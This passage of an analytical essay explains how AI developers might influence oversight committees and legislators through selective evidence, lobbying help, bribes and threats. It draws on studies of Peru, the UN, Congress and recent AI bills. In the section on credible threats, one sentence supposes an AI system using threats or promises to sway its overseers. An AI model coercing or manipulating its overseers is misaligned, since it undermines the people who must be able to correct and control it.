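It assumes that the developer can run any test it likes for free, and Akkar shows what can go wrong when it can't. Suppose members start out thinking a proposal has a 50% chance of being good. One member needs that chance to reach 80% before approving, another needs 60%, and only two tests are available. If the more demanding member decides, the developer picks a test that gets 80% of good proposals and 20% of bad ones approved. If the other member decides, it picks one that gets every good proposal approved, but also two-thirds of the bad ones. Neither member is the better decision-maker in every respect. Having only one decision-maker also gives anyone who wants to block a decision a single target.

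Private briefings are another complication. *Modes of persuasion toward unanimous consent* (2018) finds that members with closely aligned preferences favour unanimity if all the evidence is public, but not necessarily if the outsider can give each member different information.

An independent check can fail to help if the developer anticipates it. In the example with 100 systems and majority rule, suppose an outside evaluator will catch half of the unsafe systems that pass the developer's test. If the developer knows this in advance, it can loosen its test so that 60 unsafe systems pass instead of 30. The evaluator catches 30 of them, and the committee approves 30 safe systems and 30 unsafe ones, just as it did without the evaluator. To improve the outcome, the evaluator has to catch more than four-sevenths of the unsafe systems. Above that rate, fewer than 30 unsafe systems win approval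 even if the developer's test passes everything. At 80%, only 14 do. An evaluator that depends on the developer for its data may struggle to reach that standard.

These models also assume that the developer announces its test in advance and publishes the result whatever it is. A real developer may run many tests and publish only the flattering ones. Sceptical members can remove much of the benefit of hiding a result by assuming that any missing result was bad, but only if they know which tests the developer ran. Caillaud and Tirole describe similar "suspicion equilibria", in which members become pessimistic whenever an outsider with private information asks them to approve without looking, so the outsider has to let them investigate more. But members may instead come to trust an outsider who would prefer them not to look.

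All of this concerns what evidence the outsider produces. Experiments on AI persuasion address more directly how well the outsider argues.

### Doing members' work for them

Hall and Deardorff (2006) argue in *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* that most lobbying isn't meant to change anyone's mind. Legislators care about more issues than they have the time and staff to work on. A lobbyist who specialises in one issue can write a speech, analyse a bill or count likely votes for a legislator who already agrees. The legislator then gets more done on that issue, and the lobbyist doesn't have to bargain.

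How much a lobbyist gains from helping a member depends on the kind of help. Suppose a member of an oversight body has 100 hours and always spends a fifth of the available time on AI licensing. If a developer simply saves this member 20 hours of work, the member has the equivalent of 120 hours and spends 24 on licensing. The developer gains 4 hours of work on licensing, and the other 16 go to the member's other priorities.

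Suppose instead that the developer offers an hour of its staff's time for every hour the member spends on licensing. The member still spends 20 hours, so licensing gets 40. The developer has again given 20 hours, but this time licensing gains all 20. Hall and Deardorff think lobbying usually resembles this matching grant, because a lobbyist can draft an amendment but only a legislator can introduce it and negotiate with colleagues.

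The theory predicts that lobbyists will concentrate on their strongest allies, especially those who can get the most done, such as committee chairs. Helping an opponent would be counterproductive, and an undecided member might waste the help. Hall and Deardorff expect lobbyists to try to change undecided members' opinions only when the member doesn't care much about the issue, a public vote is likely to settle it, and the result is in doubt. They consider this combination uncommon in Congress, where much of the work happens before any vote. It may be more common on a small safety committee that votes on one release after another, although many of those votes would not be public.

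Public campaigns can also affect how hard members work without changing their votes. If a campaign makes voters care more about an issue, Hall and Deardorff expect its supporters in the legislature to work harder and its opponents to do less, because opponents don't want voters to notice them.

Helping members do what they already want to do avoids two problems that make other forms of influence difficult. The outsider has no deal to enforce, and it has little reason to mislead an ally who shares its goals. Hall and Deardorff also note that a lobbyist caught lying to legislators can lose their trust for good.

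Ordinary ethics rules may not catch this kind of help, because no member has sold a vote or acted against their own judgment. But the body's attention shifts towards whoever can afford to supply the most labour. Hall and Deardorff point out that public interest groups with no campaign money can also use this channel, and that legislators often seek them out, but business groups have far more to spend on it. If the sympathetic members of a safety committee can call on a company's lawyers and engineers while the critical members work alone, the committee could reach one-sided decisions even when every member is honest.

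This theory fits a legislature, where members have to write and promote proposals, better than it fits a panel that only votes yes or no. If D's vote decides the outcome, helping A doesn't lower D's price. It helps the developer only if A uses the time saved to persuade D or to shape the proposal D votes on.

### Threats that nobody carries out

In the seven-member committee, D would vote yes for a payment of 20. If the developer can also threaten D with harm that D considers as bad as losing 15, a payment of 5 is enough, because D then ends up 15 worse off whether D votes yes or refuses. If the threatened harm is as bad as losing 20, the developer doesn't have to pay anything.

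*Plata o Plomo?* (Dal Bó, Dal Bó and Di Tella, 2006) models how bribes and threats together sway officials. The title means "silver or lead", the choice Colombian drug cartels gave judges and officials between a bribe and a bullet. The model also covers lawsuits and smear campaigns, which are more relevant to most oversight bodies. An official gives in if the bribe and the threatened punishment together are at least as large as the cost of giving in.

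A threat that works costs the outsider very little, because it has to punish only those who refuse. Suppose one official in ten can't accept an offer, perhaps because someone is watching. Suppose also that each unit of bribe or punishment costs the outsider one unit. A bribe of 20 would then cost 18 on average (0.9 × 20). A bribe of 5 with a threat of 15 gives the same incentive but costs 6 on average (0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 15). In the full model, bribes and punishments both become more expensive per unit as they get larger, so the outsider uses some of each.

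Dal Bó and colleagues report that in June 2002 the Colombian guerrilla group FARC demanded that 463 mayors resign, threatening them with kidnapping and assassination. Two months later, FARC had killed two mayors and 222 had resigned. Counting only the attacks would badly underestimate the campaign's effect.

In Chamon and Kaplan's theory, an interest group can also sway a candidate by threatening to fund the opponent, which is one possible explanation for the small contributions in the Tullock paradox. In their example, a group gives $2,000 to the stronger of two candidates and threatens to give $10,000 to the opponent if the candidate doesn't support its policy. The candidate has as much reason to cooperate as if the group had offered $12,000. The weaker candidate also has a reason to cooperate, worth $8,000, because refusing would lead the group to give the rival $10,000 instead of $2,000.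 The group's influence over both candidates would appear in the records only as the $2,000 contribution.

An earlier version, *Political Threats and Patterns of Campaign Contributions* (Chamon and Kaplan 2004), found that in close enough races both candidates support the group and neither receives any money. Each would be better off if both refused, but would be worse off refusing alone.

Chamon and Kaplan predict that stricter limits on contributions can increase visible spending while reducing influence. With a legal cap of $4,000, the same $2,000 gift in their model would be worth only $6,000 in influence, because the group could threaten to give the opponent at most $4,000. The group might respond by openly giving more. A rise in reported contributions after a reform therefore wouldn't prove that the reform had failed.

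They tested the theory on elections to the House of Representatives between 1984 and 1990. Groups that gave to both parties very rarely gave to both candidates in the same race, and they gave mainly to candidates who won easily. Both patterns fit the theory, but they don't show that threats caused the giving. Nobody can observe the threats themselves, and groups have other reasons to give to likely winners, such as wanting access to whoever will hold office.

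The theory applies most directly to legislators who vote on AI bills. A large election fund could influence them even if it spends nothing in their races. Appointed experts have no election opponents to fund, but they may still worry about a lawsuit, an attack on their reputation or a campaign against their reappointment.

Threats also affect who takes the job. In the model of Dal Bó and colleagues, an official who faces only bribes is no worse off, because the bribe just compensates for giving in. Threats leave the official worse off whether he or she gives in or refuses, so capable people with other options stay away. In 2002, for example, the president of Argentina's central bank, Mario Blejer, asked for legal immunity for its directors, partly because the bank was having trouble recruiting them. Banks had found it easy to take legal action against their regulators. Congress refused, and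 Blejer resigned.

Paying officials more makes bribes less tempting, but it may also lead outsiders to make threats. *Plata y Plomo* (Pulejo and Querubín, 2023) studied higher pay for local politicians in Italy. Better-paid politicians were more likely to prevent corruption in public contracts, but criminals also attacked them more often. The paper attributes the change to how politicians behaved in office, not to better people running for it. Most companies dealing with an AI regulator won't resort to violence, so the result may not carry over, but it suggests that blocking one means of influence can increase the use of another.

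### What makes a threat credible?

Dal Bó and colleagues assume that officials believe the threat. To be believed in practice, an outsider needs the means to carry out the threat, a way of knowing how the member voted, and a reason to follow through after the vote. The reason is often the hardest to have, because once D has voted no, punishing D costs money and doesn't change the result.

As with pivotal offers, a company may carry out a threat to protect its reputation. Some threats are credible even without that motive. A company has reason to fund a legislator's opponent if the opponent would be friendlier to it, even if it made no threat. A threat to withdraw a product from a country is also credible if complying with the rule would cost more than leaving. An AI system's threats may be as hard to believe as its promises.

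Members also have to believe that the outsider will leave them alone if they cooperate. If D expects a smear campaign either way, D might as well vote no.

As with the pivotal offer, the outsider can't afford to carry out a threat against everyone. An outsider with enough money to punish one member can frighten many, as long as each expects the others to give in. But if they all refuse together, the outsider can punish only one. Members who trust each other are therefore harder to sway with threats than members who decide in isolation.

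A threat can hurt the outsider who makes it, because the member has to know about it for it to work and can make it public if they can prove it. Dal Bó and colleagues note that an attack in the courts or the press may even backfire, because voters may take it as a sign that the official is honest, but only if people know who is behind the attack. An accusation that could plausibly have come from a legitimate source still damages the official.

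## What have pivotal votes cost in practice, and whom do lobbyists approach?

Few actual vote prices are known, because outsiders who buy votes seldom keep accounts and almost never share them. The best evidence comes from one surviving bribery archive and from published government data on foreign aid and US campaign donations.

### What Montesinos paid in Peru

In the 1990s Vladimiro Montesinos, who ran Peru's intelligence service under President Alberto Fujimori, bribed legislators, judges and media owners. He asked for written receipts and had many of the meetings filmed. In *How to Subvert Democracy*, McMillan and Zoido (2004) used these records to work out what he paid between 1998 and 2000.

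| Who received the money | Typical bribe per month | Total per month |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Members of Congress | $5,000 to $20,000 | under $300,000 |
| Senior judges | $5,000 to $10,000 | about $250,000 (a guess from incomplete records) |
| Television channels | $500,000 to $1.5 million for the three best documented | over $3 million |

After the 2000 election, Fujimori's party held 51 of the 120 seats in Congress and needed ten more for a majority. Montesinos paid 12 opposition members to change parties and another five to stay where they were and act as informants. Most received roughly one to four times their official monthly pay, which had been about $4,500 in 1995. The whole operation in Congress cost less than 4% of the money reaching the intelligence service each month, which Montesinos's bookkeeper put at $8 million or more.

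Legislators were cheap because Montesinos needed only ten of the 69 opposition members, so one who asked for too much could lose the deal to a colleague. He bought two more than he needed so that no single defector could take away the majority. On the Supreme Court, he needed only three of the five judges.

Television was different because each major channel was, in effect, a veto point. One honest channel could tell the whole country what the others were hiding. Suppose silence from every major channel is worth 100 to the government and silence from all but one is worth nothing. The last owner to agree can then demand a large part of the 100, whatever the others accepted.

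McMillan and Zoido add a second reason. Call the value of control V(M, J), where M is 1 if the government controls the media and 0 if it doesn't, and J is the same for the judges. They argue that

V(1, 1) > V(1, 0) > 0, but V(0, 1) = 0

Capturing judges is worthwhile only if the media are captured too, because otherwise the public finds out and reacts. An outsider trying to buy influence in such a system will pay most for the part that gives the others their value, which here is the media. AI oversight could work the same way if a regulator can act only on what an independent evaluator publishes. Influence over the evaluator might then be worth more to a developer than any vote on the regulator's board.

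McMillan and Zoido conclude that television was the strongest check on the government. That goes a little beyond the evidence, because the size of a bribe also depends on the recipient's wealth and bargaining skill. One legislator got $50,000 a month, apparently because she negotiated hard and the deal included her husband, a mayor.

The list also has no price for Channel N, the station that mattered most in the end. It was a cable channel with only tens of thousands of viewers, and Montesinos never bribed it. He may have thought it was too small, or its owners may have valued their reputation too highly to sell. In September 2000 it repeatedly showed a video of him paying a legislator to change sides. The larger channels then showed it too, and the government fell.

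The records also show how an outsider can make its promises credible. Montesinos paid by the month, so either side could stop if the other cheated. He monitored the news around the clock to check that the channels were keeping their side of the deal. He could also use the videos against anyone who turned on him, although they incriminated him as well.

He could also punish people who refused. The majority owner of Channel 2 said he had turned down $19 million for a veto over his news programmes. The government later stripped him of his citizenship, so he could no longer legally own the channel. That led to demonstrations in Lima and a condemnation from the US House of Representatives, so silencing a channel by force did political damage even to a ruthless government.

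These prices are the best we have, but they come from a single regime that also used blackmail and favours, so the cash understates what it took to win people over. The prices also mostly leave out people who refused. And the legislators sold their loyalty for a five-year term, so we can't work out the price of a single vote from their monthly bribes.

### A temporary seat on the UN Security Council

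Ten of the Security Council's members hold temporary two-year seats and can't run for immediate re-election. *How Much Is a Seat on the Security Council Worth?* (Kuziemko and Werker, 2006) examines whether developing countries receive more aid while they hold one of these seats. It compares the aid each country received in its years on the council with the aid it received in other years between 1946 and 2001, adjusting for regional trends and for changes that affected every country in a given year.

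US aid to a country was 59% higher during its term on the Council, or about $16 million more a year for a typical developing country. Vote buying may not be the reason, since serving on the Council might draw attention to a country's needs, or countries might win seats just as they become more important in general.

Two further results make these explanations less likely. First, Kuziemko and Werker ranked years by how many *New York Times* articles mentioned the Security Council. In the quietest third of years, temporary members received essentially no extra US aid. In the busiest third, their aid rose by about 170%, or $45 million. Countries start campaigning for a seat years in advance, so they can't arrange to serve just when their vote will be valuable. Second, aid rose in the year a country won election, peaked in the second year of its term and then fell back close to the old level.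 If the Council had simply made donors aware of a country's poverty, we would expect the extra aid to last.

Some of the money may have reached members indirectly, through UN agencies. Aid from these agencies to temporary members rose by 53% in important years, and the clearest increase came from UNICEF, whose directors had all been American. An outsider can evidently reward a member through an organisation it influences but doesn't own.

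Kuziemko and Werker can't show that the aid changed any votes, because nobody knows how a country would have voted without it. Sponsors also usually find out where members stand before they call a vote, so most resolutions pass unanimously. The 59% figure is imprecise (significant only at the 10% level), and the estimate for important years is more convincing. Countries can also withdraw aid to punish a vote. Yemen lost US aid after it refused to support the use of force against Iraq.

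The payments are hard to explain by formal voting power. A standard index gives each permanent member 19.6% of the power on the Council and each temporary member less than 0.2%, but it averages over every order in which members might join a coalition. Once the five permanent members agree, a resolution still needs four of the ten temporary members, and theirs may be the only votes in doubt. In the model used by Le Breton and colleagues, each temporary member receives a seventh of a permanent member's payment, which is also a larger share than the index would suggest.

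Vreeland and Dreher also conclude that a seat makes financial favours more likely, and they ask whether the money helps or harms the recipient countries. Later researchers have started to link aid to how temporary members vote, which is closer to our question than whether they hold a seat. A powerful government may prefer to send such favours through a multilateral lender because this looks more neutral, but if it does so often, the lender will lose its reputation for neutrality.

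The value of a seat on an AI oversight body with rotating members depends on what the body is reviewing at the time. A panel that mostly handles routine renewals may attract no attention until the month it reviews an important model.

### Too many narrow wins

*Vote Buying in the US Congress* (Matter, Roberti and Slotwinski, 2019) looks for signs of vote buying in 12,404 roll calls in the House of Representatives from 1990 to 2014. Its premise is that an outsider who sees a bill falling just short will pay only as many members as the bill needs to pass, which would turn narrow defeats into narrow wins. Suppose that without any influence, 100 bills would lose narrowly and 100 would win narrowly. If outsiders rescue 30 of the losing bills, there will be 70 narrow defeats and 130 narrow wins, or 1.86 wins for each defeat.

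The real ratio was almost exactly that. Matter and colleagues also added up the donations to all House members on each day in the four weeks before and after each vote, then compared the days around narrow wins with the days around narrow defeats.

| | All years | Election years | Other years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Narrow wins for each narrow defeat | 1.85 | 3.1 | 1.2 |
| Extra donations per day around narrow wins | $194,000 | $285,000 | $54,000 |

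In years without an election, neither difference was statistically significant. In election years, when members most need money, donations were higher from about ten days before a narrow win until the day after it, and again two to three weeks later. Matter and colleagues suggest that donors first motivate members and then reward them. The extra money before the vote matters most for their argument, because donors who only wanted to reward a win would have had to wait for the result.

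Several other checks support this. The pattern appeared for subjects such as agriculture and energy, where small, well-organised industries have a lot at stake, but not for subjects such as civil rights and social welfare. Donations below $100, which presumably come from ordinary supporters, did not jump. Both the surplus of narrow wins and the jump in donations grew after the Supreme Court's 2010 decision in *Citizens United* loosened the limits on political spending, although a before-and-after comparison can't show that the decision caused the increases.

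These dollar figures aren't prices, though, because nobody can tell which donation was for which bill. Matter and colleagues match donations to votes only by date, and the eight-week windows around different votes overlap heavily, so the same donation can count towards dozens of votes. One number also looks wrong. They report that in election years, donations to members who voted yes were $3.4 million a day higher around narrow wins, but their graphs show the whole House receiving only about $1 million a day. Their method probably counts a donation several times when several votes fall on the same day. The direction of the result may still be right, but we shouldn't rely on its size.

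### Votes held in reserve

Party leaders could produce a surplus of narrow wins without any money from outsiders. They often ask reluctant members to promise a yes vote "if you need me". If the count is close, the leader calls in enough promises to win. If the bill is clearly going to pass or fail, the leader lets these members vote as they like. As a result, bills tend to pass narrowly or fail by a wide margin.

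Tip O'Neill, a former Speaker of the House, told a story about Sam Rayburn, who held the post in the 1950s. A member who regretted promising his vote on an oil bill asked Rayburn to release him. Rayburn told him to sit in the front row and wait for a sign from the doorkeeper. The member took his seat and found thirteen others waiting for the same sign, and Rayburn won without needing his vote.

This arrangement is similar to a pivotal offer, because the leader asks for the difficult vote only if it matters, but a reserve promise lets most of the members vote no, while a pivotal offer has them all vote yes. The leader can also split the payment, giving one favour now and another only if the vote is needed. If there is an even chance of needing the vote, a favour worth 3 now and another worth 4 later cost the same on average as a single favour worth 10 that is due only if the vote is needed.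 The two smaller favours are easier to hide, and early promises make it harder for an opponent to build a rival coalition.

The voting record fits this account. Between 1975 and 1998, presidents won about 60% of the votes in Congress that the magazine *Congressional Quarterly* listed as key and on which they took a position. But they won 26 of the 34 House votes decided by a margin of six or less, and 15 of the 18 Senate votes decided by a single vote. Their median margin in the House was 50 votes when they won and 69 when they lost.

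Members can see how a vote is going before they cast their own. In June 1990 the House voted on a constitutional amendment to ban flag burning, which needed a two-thirds majority. When the 144th no vote ensured its defeat, 124 members had not yet voted. Of these, 91 then voted for the amendment, which was popular with the public.

A House vote stays open for at least 15 minutes while a board displays each member's choice. This is a problem for Matter and colleagues, who think it unlikely that members wait to see whether their votes matter. They argue that House members vote almost simultaneously and can't see what others have done.

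Their better reply is that reserve promises explain the narrow wins but not the donations. That is fair, but the donations could have another cause. The majority party's leaders control most of what reaches the floor, and they try to avoid votes they would narrowly lose. Narrow wins are therefore more likely to be the leaders' own bills, while narrow defeats probably include more amendments from the minority. Donors may be more active when the leadership's major bills come up. Leaders can also reward members with money from campaign funds they control.

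This is good evidence that somebody manages close votes in the House, but weaker evidence that donors do. If leaders manage them, an outsider has another reason to approach an oversight body's chair, who may already know which members are wavering and have favours to offer them.

A member who casts the deciding vote can lose their seat over it. In 1993 a first-term Democrat from Pennsylvania had told voters that she would oppose any tax increase, but had privately promised to support President Clinton's budget if her vote was needed. It was, and the budget passed by one vote. She lost her seat the following year, partly because everyone could see that her vote had decided the result.

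### The same vote, five years apart

Later votes on the US sugar programme, which gave us the 1985 price of $3,000 a vote, come close to a repeat trial. In 2013 the House voted 221 to 206 against an amendment to cut back the programme. The industry then raised its donations to sitting members by more than half, after inflation. In 2018 a very similar amendment lost by 278 to 137.

Comparing each district's two votes controls for anything about the district that stayed the same, such as whether its farmers grow sugar. In the 93 districts whose vote changed, the estimated chance of a vote for reform was about 75% with no sugar money and about 20% with $15,500. The result is similar for the 53 members who were in office both times and switched sides, and it holds when the comparison includes only donations made before the vote.

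The industry's donations rose by about 300% in the 32 districts where a member who had voted for reform in 2013 had left and the replacement voted against it. They rose by about two-thirds for the 47 members who personally switched from supporting reform to opposing it. New members usually need money more, and they don't have to explain a change of mind.

This is stronger evidence than a simple correlation, but a member who came to favour the sugar programme for other reasons might have attracted more donations as a result. The estimate also depends entirely on districts that changed, so we can learn little from it about members with fixed opinions. The sugar industry also had almost no opposition. In 2018 it gave sitting House members $5.2 million, while the three largest US sweet makers, which would benefit from cheaper sugar, gave about $153,000 between them.

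Selling (2023) writes in *Either with Us or Against Us* that political scientists have repeatedly failed to link companies' donations to how members of Congress vote, which matches the survey by Ansolabehere and colleagues. But studies of one industry and one clear benefit find an effect more often, and an AI developer seeking a single exemption looks more like the sugar industry than like business as a whole.

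### Does money buy a meeting?

An outsider usually has to get a member's attention before persuading them. Kalla and Broockman (2016), in *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*, tested whether donors get it more easily. A political organisation asked 191 congressional offices to meet some of its own members, who lived in the districts and had donated to campaigns. It told a random selection of the offices that the visitors were donors and did not tell the rest. Senior officials made themselves available three to four times as often when their office had been told.

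Because chance alone decided which offices knew, the difference can't come from donors being richer or better connected than other people. AJPS's *How Campaign Money Facilitates Access to Policymakers* (2015) explains that most earlier evidence couldn't separate the effect of donations from everything else about donors, so this was an advance. But the experiment measured meetings rather than votes, and involved only one organisation. An office might also have taken a donation as a sign that the visitor was unusually interested in politics.

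Jenkins, Landgrave and Martinez found a different result in local government. For *Do political donors have greater access to government officials?*, they sent freedom-of-information requests to municipalities in five US states and found no evidence that donors had better access. The two results are compatible, because a legislator has little time and few rules about how to spend it, while a city is legally obliged to answer records requests, and a clerk often does the work. If that explains the difference, an AI regulator could give outsiders more equal access by handling their evidence through a formal procedure, and would be most exposed where its director chooses whom to meet.

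### What a committee seat is worth

The return on lobbying seems to depend heavily on which committees the outsider's own legislator sits on. In *Academic Earmarks and the Returns to Lobbying*, de Figueiredo and Silverman (2006) studied US universities that lobbied for earmarks, grants that Congress writes into spending bills for a named recipient. The House and Senate appropriations committees control this money, so the researchers asked whether lobbying paid off more for a university whose own representative or senator sat on one of them.

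Lobbying brought in more money for universities represented on a congressional appropriations committee, but the estimated advantage changed a lot between versions of the study. In their 2002 working paper, de Figueiredo and Silverman estimated that a dollar of lobbying brought in about nothing for universities without a committee member, $11 to $17 for those with one in the Senate and $20 to $36 for those with one in the House. By 2005, the estimates reported in Marginal Revolution's *Academic rent-seeking and direct appropriations* (2005) were $1.56 without a committee member and more than $4.50 with one. Because the highest estimate fell so far, the dollar figures deserve less trust than the finding that universities with a committee member got more per dollar.

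Universities with a committee member also spent less on lobbying, and even those that didn't lobby tended to receive more. Many of these legislators presumably wanted to help their local university anyway. The high return therefore shows how much an outsider can gain from a well-placed member who is already sympathetic, and is a poor guide to the price of changing a hostile member's vote.

People who lose their committee seats provide a cleaner test, because their power changes while their opinions stay the same. Marginal Revolution notes that a university's earmarks tend to rise when a senator from its state joins the appropriations committee and fall when the senator leaves. *Money in Exile* (2016), by Eleanor Neff Powell and Justin Grimmer, studied donations to House members who had to leave a committee after their party lost seats. The industries that the committee oversees cut their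 donations to these members and gave to the committee's new members instead, even though the new members came from the other party.

Donors who were only supporting people they agreed with would have had no reason to move their money so quickly. These donors seem to be paying for access to whoever holds the seat. Fouirnaies and Hall (2016) argue in *How Do Interest Groups Seek Access to Committees?* that groups that value a committee should also value access to whoever assigns its seats. For an AI oversight body, that would be the minister, board or chief executive who appoints the members.

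### Fence-sitters, opponents or friends?

The vote-buying models predict that outsiders will approach members who are close to indifferent, and some of the evidence fits. For each bill, Matter and colleagues used past votes to rank House members by how likely they were to vote yes. Members near the middle of the ranking received the most money, especially when the vote was close. This pattern was clearest for bills that seemed likely to fail narrowly but then passed. The evidence is only suggestive, because members in the middle often represent competitive districts, where they need to raise more money whatever the House is voting on, and they received somewhat more around lopsided votes too.

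In the 1990s David Austen-Smith and John Wright argued that lobbyists should concentrate on opponents, meaning members who would otherwise vote against them. In their theory, lobbying supplies information, and lobbyists have no reason to inform a member who already plans to vote their way. They need to approach allies only if the other side has started lobbying them, a response that Austen-Smith and Wright called "counteractive" lobbying. They tested the theory on the Senate's 1987 fight over Robert Bork's nomination to the Supreme Court and reported that the pattern of lobbying fitted it.

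Marie Hojnacki and David Kimball studied how interest groups chose which House committee members to contact about particular bills, and found that groups mostly contacted their allies. Groups were more willing to approach an undecided or opposed member when they had strong support in that member's district. Hojnacki and Kimball found little evidence that groups contacted allies just to counteract their opponents. Their findings fit Hall and Deardorff's idea of lobbying as help.

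These results are less contradictory than they look, partly because the researchers measured different things. Suppose a developer wants approval from the seven-member committee in the earlier examples. It spends 40 hours helping A and B, who already agree with it, draft the conditions of the release. It then spends one hour each with C and D and gives them favours worth 25 in total. A researcher who counts hours in this campaign will conclude that lobbyists approach their allies, while one who counts favours will conclude that they approach fence-sitters.

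The answer also depends on when the researcher records members' opinions. Before the campaign, C and D oppose the release. If the researcher asks them after the developer has won them over, they look like allies, and the developer seems to have spent all its time on allies. Party labels cause similar confusion. The members Montesinos bought all belonged to the opposition, so they count as opponents by party. But he chose 17 of the 69 opposition members, and those 17 may have been close to indifferent, which would make them fence-sitters if the researcher classified them by price.

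Whom lobbyists approach probably also depends on the stage of the decision. Allies are most useful while members are still writing a proposal, and undecided members matter more once a fixed text faces a close vote. Congress spends far more time drafting bills than holding close votes, so a study of all lobbying there will mostly find lobbyists working with allies.

To settle the dispute, researchers would need to record each member's position before the lobbying starts, and then every meeting, payment and piece of help until the vote. If the vote-buying models are right, the outsider's effort should shift towards C and D as a close vote approaches and stop once the result is certain. If lobbying is mainly a form of help, the effort should stay with A and B however close the vote is. If Austen-Smith and Wright are right, the developer should contact A and B only after a rival has tried to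 win them over.

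## Where has the AI industry applied its influence, and did it work?

AI developers and investors have done best where one executive could veto or rewrite a bill, and worst where they needed a majority of legislators or voters. One governor vetoed a bill that most of them opposed, and another governor weakened a different bill. But the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a provision that many of them wanted, and in November 2026 their largest election network lost most of its competitive races.

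This is roughly what we'd expect if blocking a decision costs less than obtaining one. But the record is short, and in every case people outside the industry wanted the same result for their own reasons.

### California: one signature

California's Senate Bill 1047 would have required developers to write and follow safety plans for AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. The legislature passed it in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later.

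A bill needs 41 of the 80 votes in the State Assembly and 21 of the 40 in the State Senate. This one got just under 50 in the Assembly and 30 in the Senate. To defeat it in the legislature, its opponents would have had to turn about eight supporters in the Assembly or ten in the Senate. Otherwise, they needed only Governor Newsom to veto it. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. The bill's supporters were about five votes short of that in the Assembly, and the legislature had not overridden a governor since around 1980.

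Much of the lobbying was public. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill in letters, and eight California Democrats in Congress asked Newsom to veto it. Anthropic asked for changes, got many of them, and then told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Elon Musk, who owned the developer xAI, supported the bill.

Nobody has documented how much any of this mattered to Newsom. In his veto message, he objected that the bill covered models according to their size and cost, and so would miss smaller models used in dangerous ways. Even without lobbying, the governor of a state with so many AI companies might also worry about driving them away.

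The bill's opponents won concessions before the final vote. In the Assembly's Appropriations Committee, legislators dropped a proposed new regulator and limited the attorney general's power to sue before any harm had occurred. Newsom vetoed the bill but signed a narrower law a year later.

### The Senate: 48 votes more than needed

In 2025 the industry sought a decision instead. OpenAI asked the White House for relief from state AI laws in a public submission in March. The *Financial Times* reported that lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft were pushing for a ban on such laws. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued against a ban in the *New York Times*.

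The House of Representatives put a ten-year ban into a large budget bill, which needs only a simple majority in the Senate instead of 60 votes. There were 53 Republican senators, and the vice-president could break a tie in their favour. If every Democrat opposed the ban, its supporters could lose at most three Republicans.

Senator Ted Cruz, who led the effort to ban state AI regulation, offered a five-year ban with exceptions to Marsha Blackburn, a Republican colleague who wanted to protect her state's law on musicians' voices. She accepted, then withdrew her support. On 1 July the Senate, including Cruz, voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban, when 51 votes would have been enough.

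The margin probably exaggerates the opposition. As in the flag-burning vote, members had little reason to take an unpopular position once they knew the result. But the ban's supporters had failed to hold even a bare majority in a chamber their party controlled. Governors and state attorneys general from both parties had campaigned against the ban, as had child-safety groups. These opponents had much less money than the companies, but they could turn constituents against members who voted for it.

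The companies and investors who wanted a ban kept pushing after the Senate vote. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) describes the industry's election spending as part of that effort, aimed mainly at a single national framework. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An order can't repeal a state law by itself, so the industry got less than it would have from Congress.

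### New York: a governor who could edit

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, a safety law for the most advanced AI models, in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, after its sponsors agreed to amendments that the legislature would pass the following year. The amendments removed a ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk of serious harm and cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million.

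A governor who can demand amendments is more useful to an outsider than one who can only say yes or no. Hochul could have vetoed the bill if the sponsors had refused her amendments, so she could demand any version they preferred to having no law. The chair in the agenda-setting model has the same power. More than two-thirds of each chamber had voted for the original bill, which was in principle enough to override a veto. But members who vote for a bill won't necessarily fight their own party's governor over it, so the sponsors couldn't count on an override.

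Technology companies and investors lobbied against the original bill. While Hochul was deciding, a new industry election group called Leading the Future announced a campaign against Alex Bores, one of the bill's sponsors, who was running for Congress. The claim that either affected Hochul is only an inference. The amended law resembles California's, and a governor could sensibly want two large states to have similar rules.

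### Brussels: a late code and a fixed date

The European Union's AI Act sets requirements for developers of general-purpose models, and a voluntary code of practice describes how they can meet them. Independent experts drafted the code, with comments from about a thousand participants, and the European Commission had to approve it. The code was due on 2 May 2025, but the Commission didn't publish it until 10 July.

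The companies had good access to the drafters, since the Commission invited model developers to separate workshops with them. Two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, complained in April 2025 that civil society had much less opportunity to take part. The US government also objected to the code. None of this proves that lobbying caused the delay, because having a thousand participants could also have slowed the drafting.

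The delay gained the companies little, because their legal obligations did not depend on the code and began on 2 August 2025 as planned. Meta refused to sign the code and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, but the Act still applied to both. Postponing the obligations would have required new legislation.

In July 2025 more than 40 European companies, including the developer Mistral, asked for a two-year pause in parts of the EU's AI Act. The Commission refused, but in November it proposed postponing the rules for high-risk uses of AI by up to 16 months. The companies' request may have contributed, but the technical standards that firms needed in order to comply were also late. The people who write the standards can create an argument for delaying the law by finishing late, whether or not they intend to.

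### How much have they spent?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent 22% more on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, and nearly 60% more than a year earlier, according to *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, an article by the watchdog group POGO. The American Action Forum, a nonprofit that POGO cites, counts at least 99 AI bills in the current Congress.

Much more money has gone to elections, mainly through *super PACs*, committees that can spend unlimited amounts on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) adds up what AI companies, executives and investors gave to these groups and related nonprofits before the 2026 midterms. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) uses federal records to divide the groups' spending on candidates by camp.

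| | Amount |
| --- | --- |
| Federal lobbying by OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia, July to September 2026 | about $7.5 million |
| Federal lobbying by the same three companies since the start of 2024 | about $37 million |
| Gifts to AI-linked election groups and nonprofits | over $180 million |
| Spending on candidates by groups that want light regulation | $27.9 million |
| Spending on candidates by groups that want stronger regulation | $44.4 million |

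Leading the Future is the main network in favour of light regulation. Gage reports that the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave it $25 million, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, together gave another $25 million. Its main rival, Public First, wants stronger safeguards, and Anthropic has given $40 million to the nonprofit linked to it.

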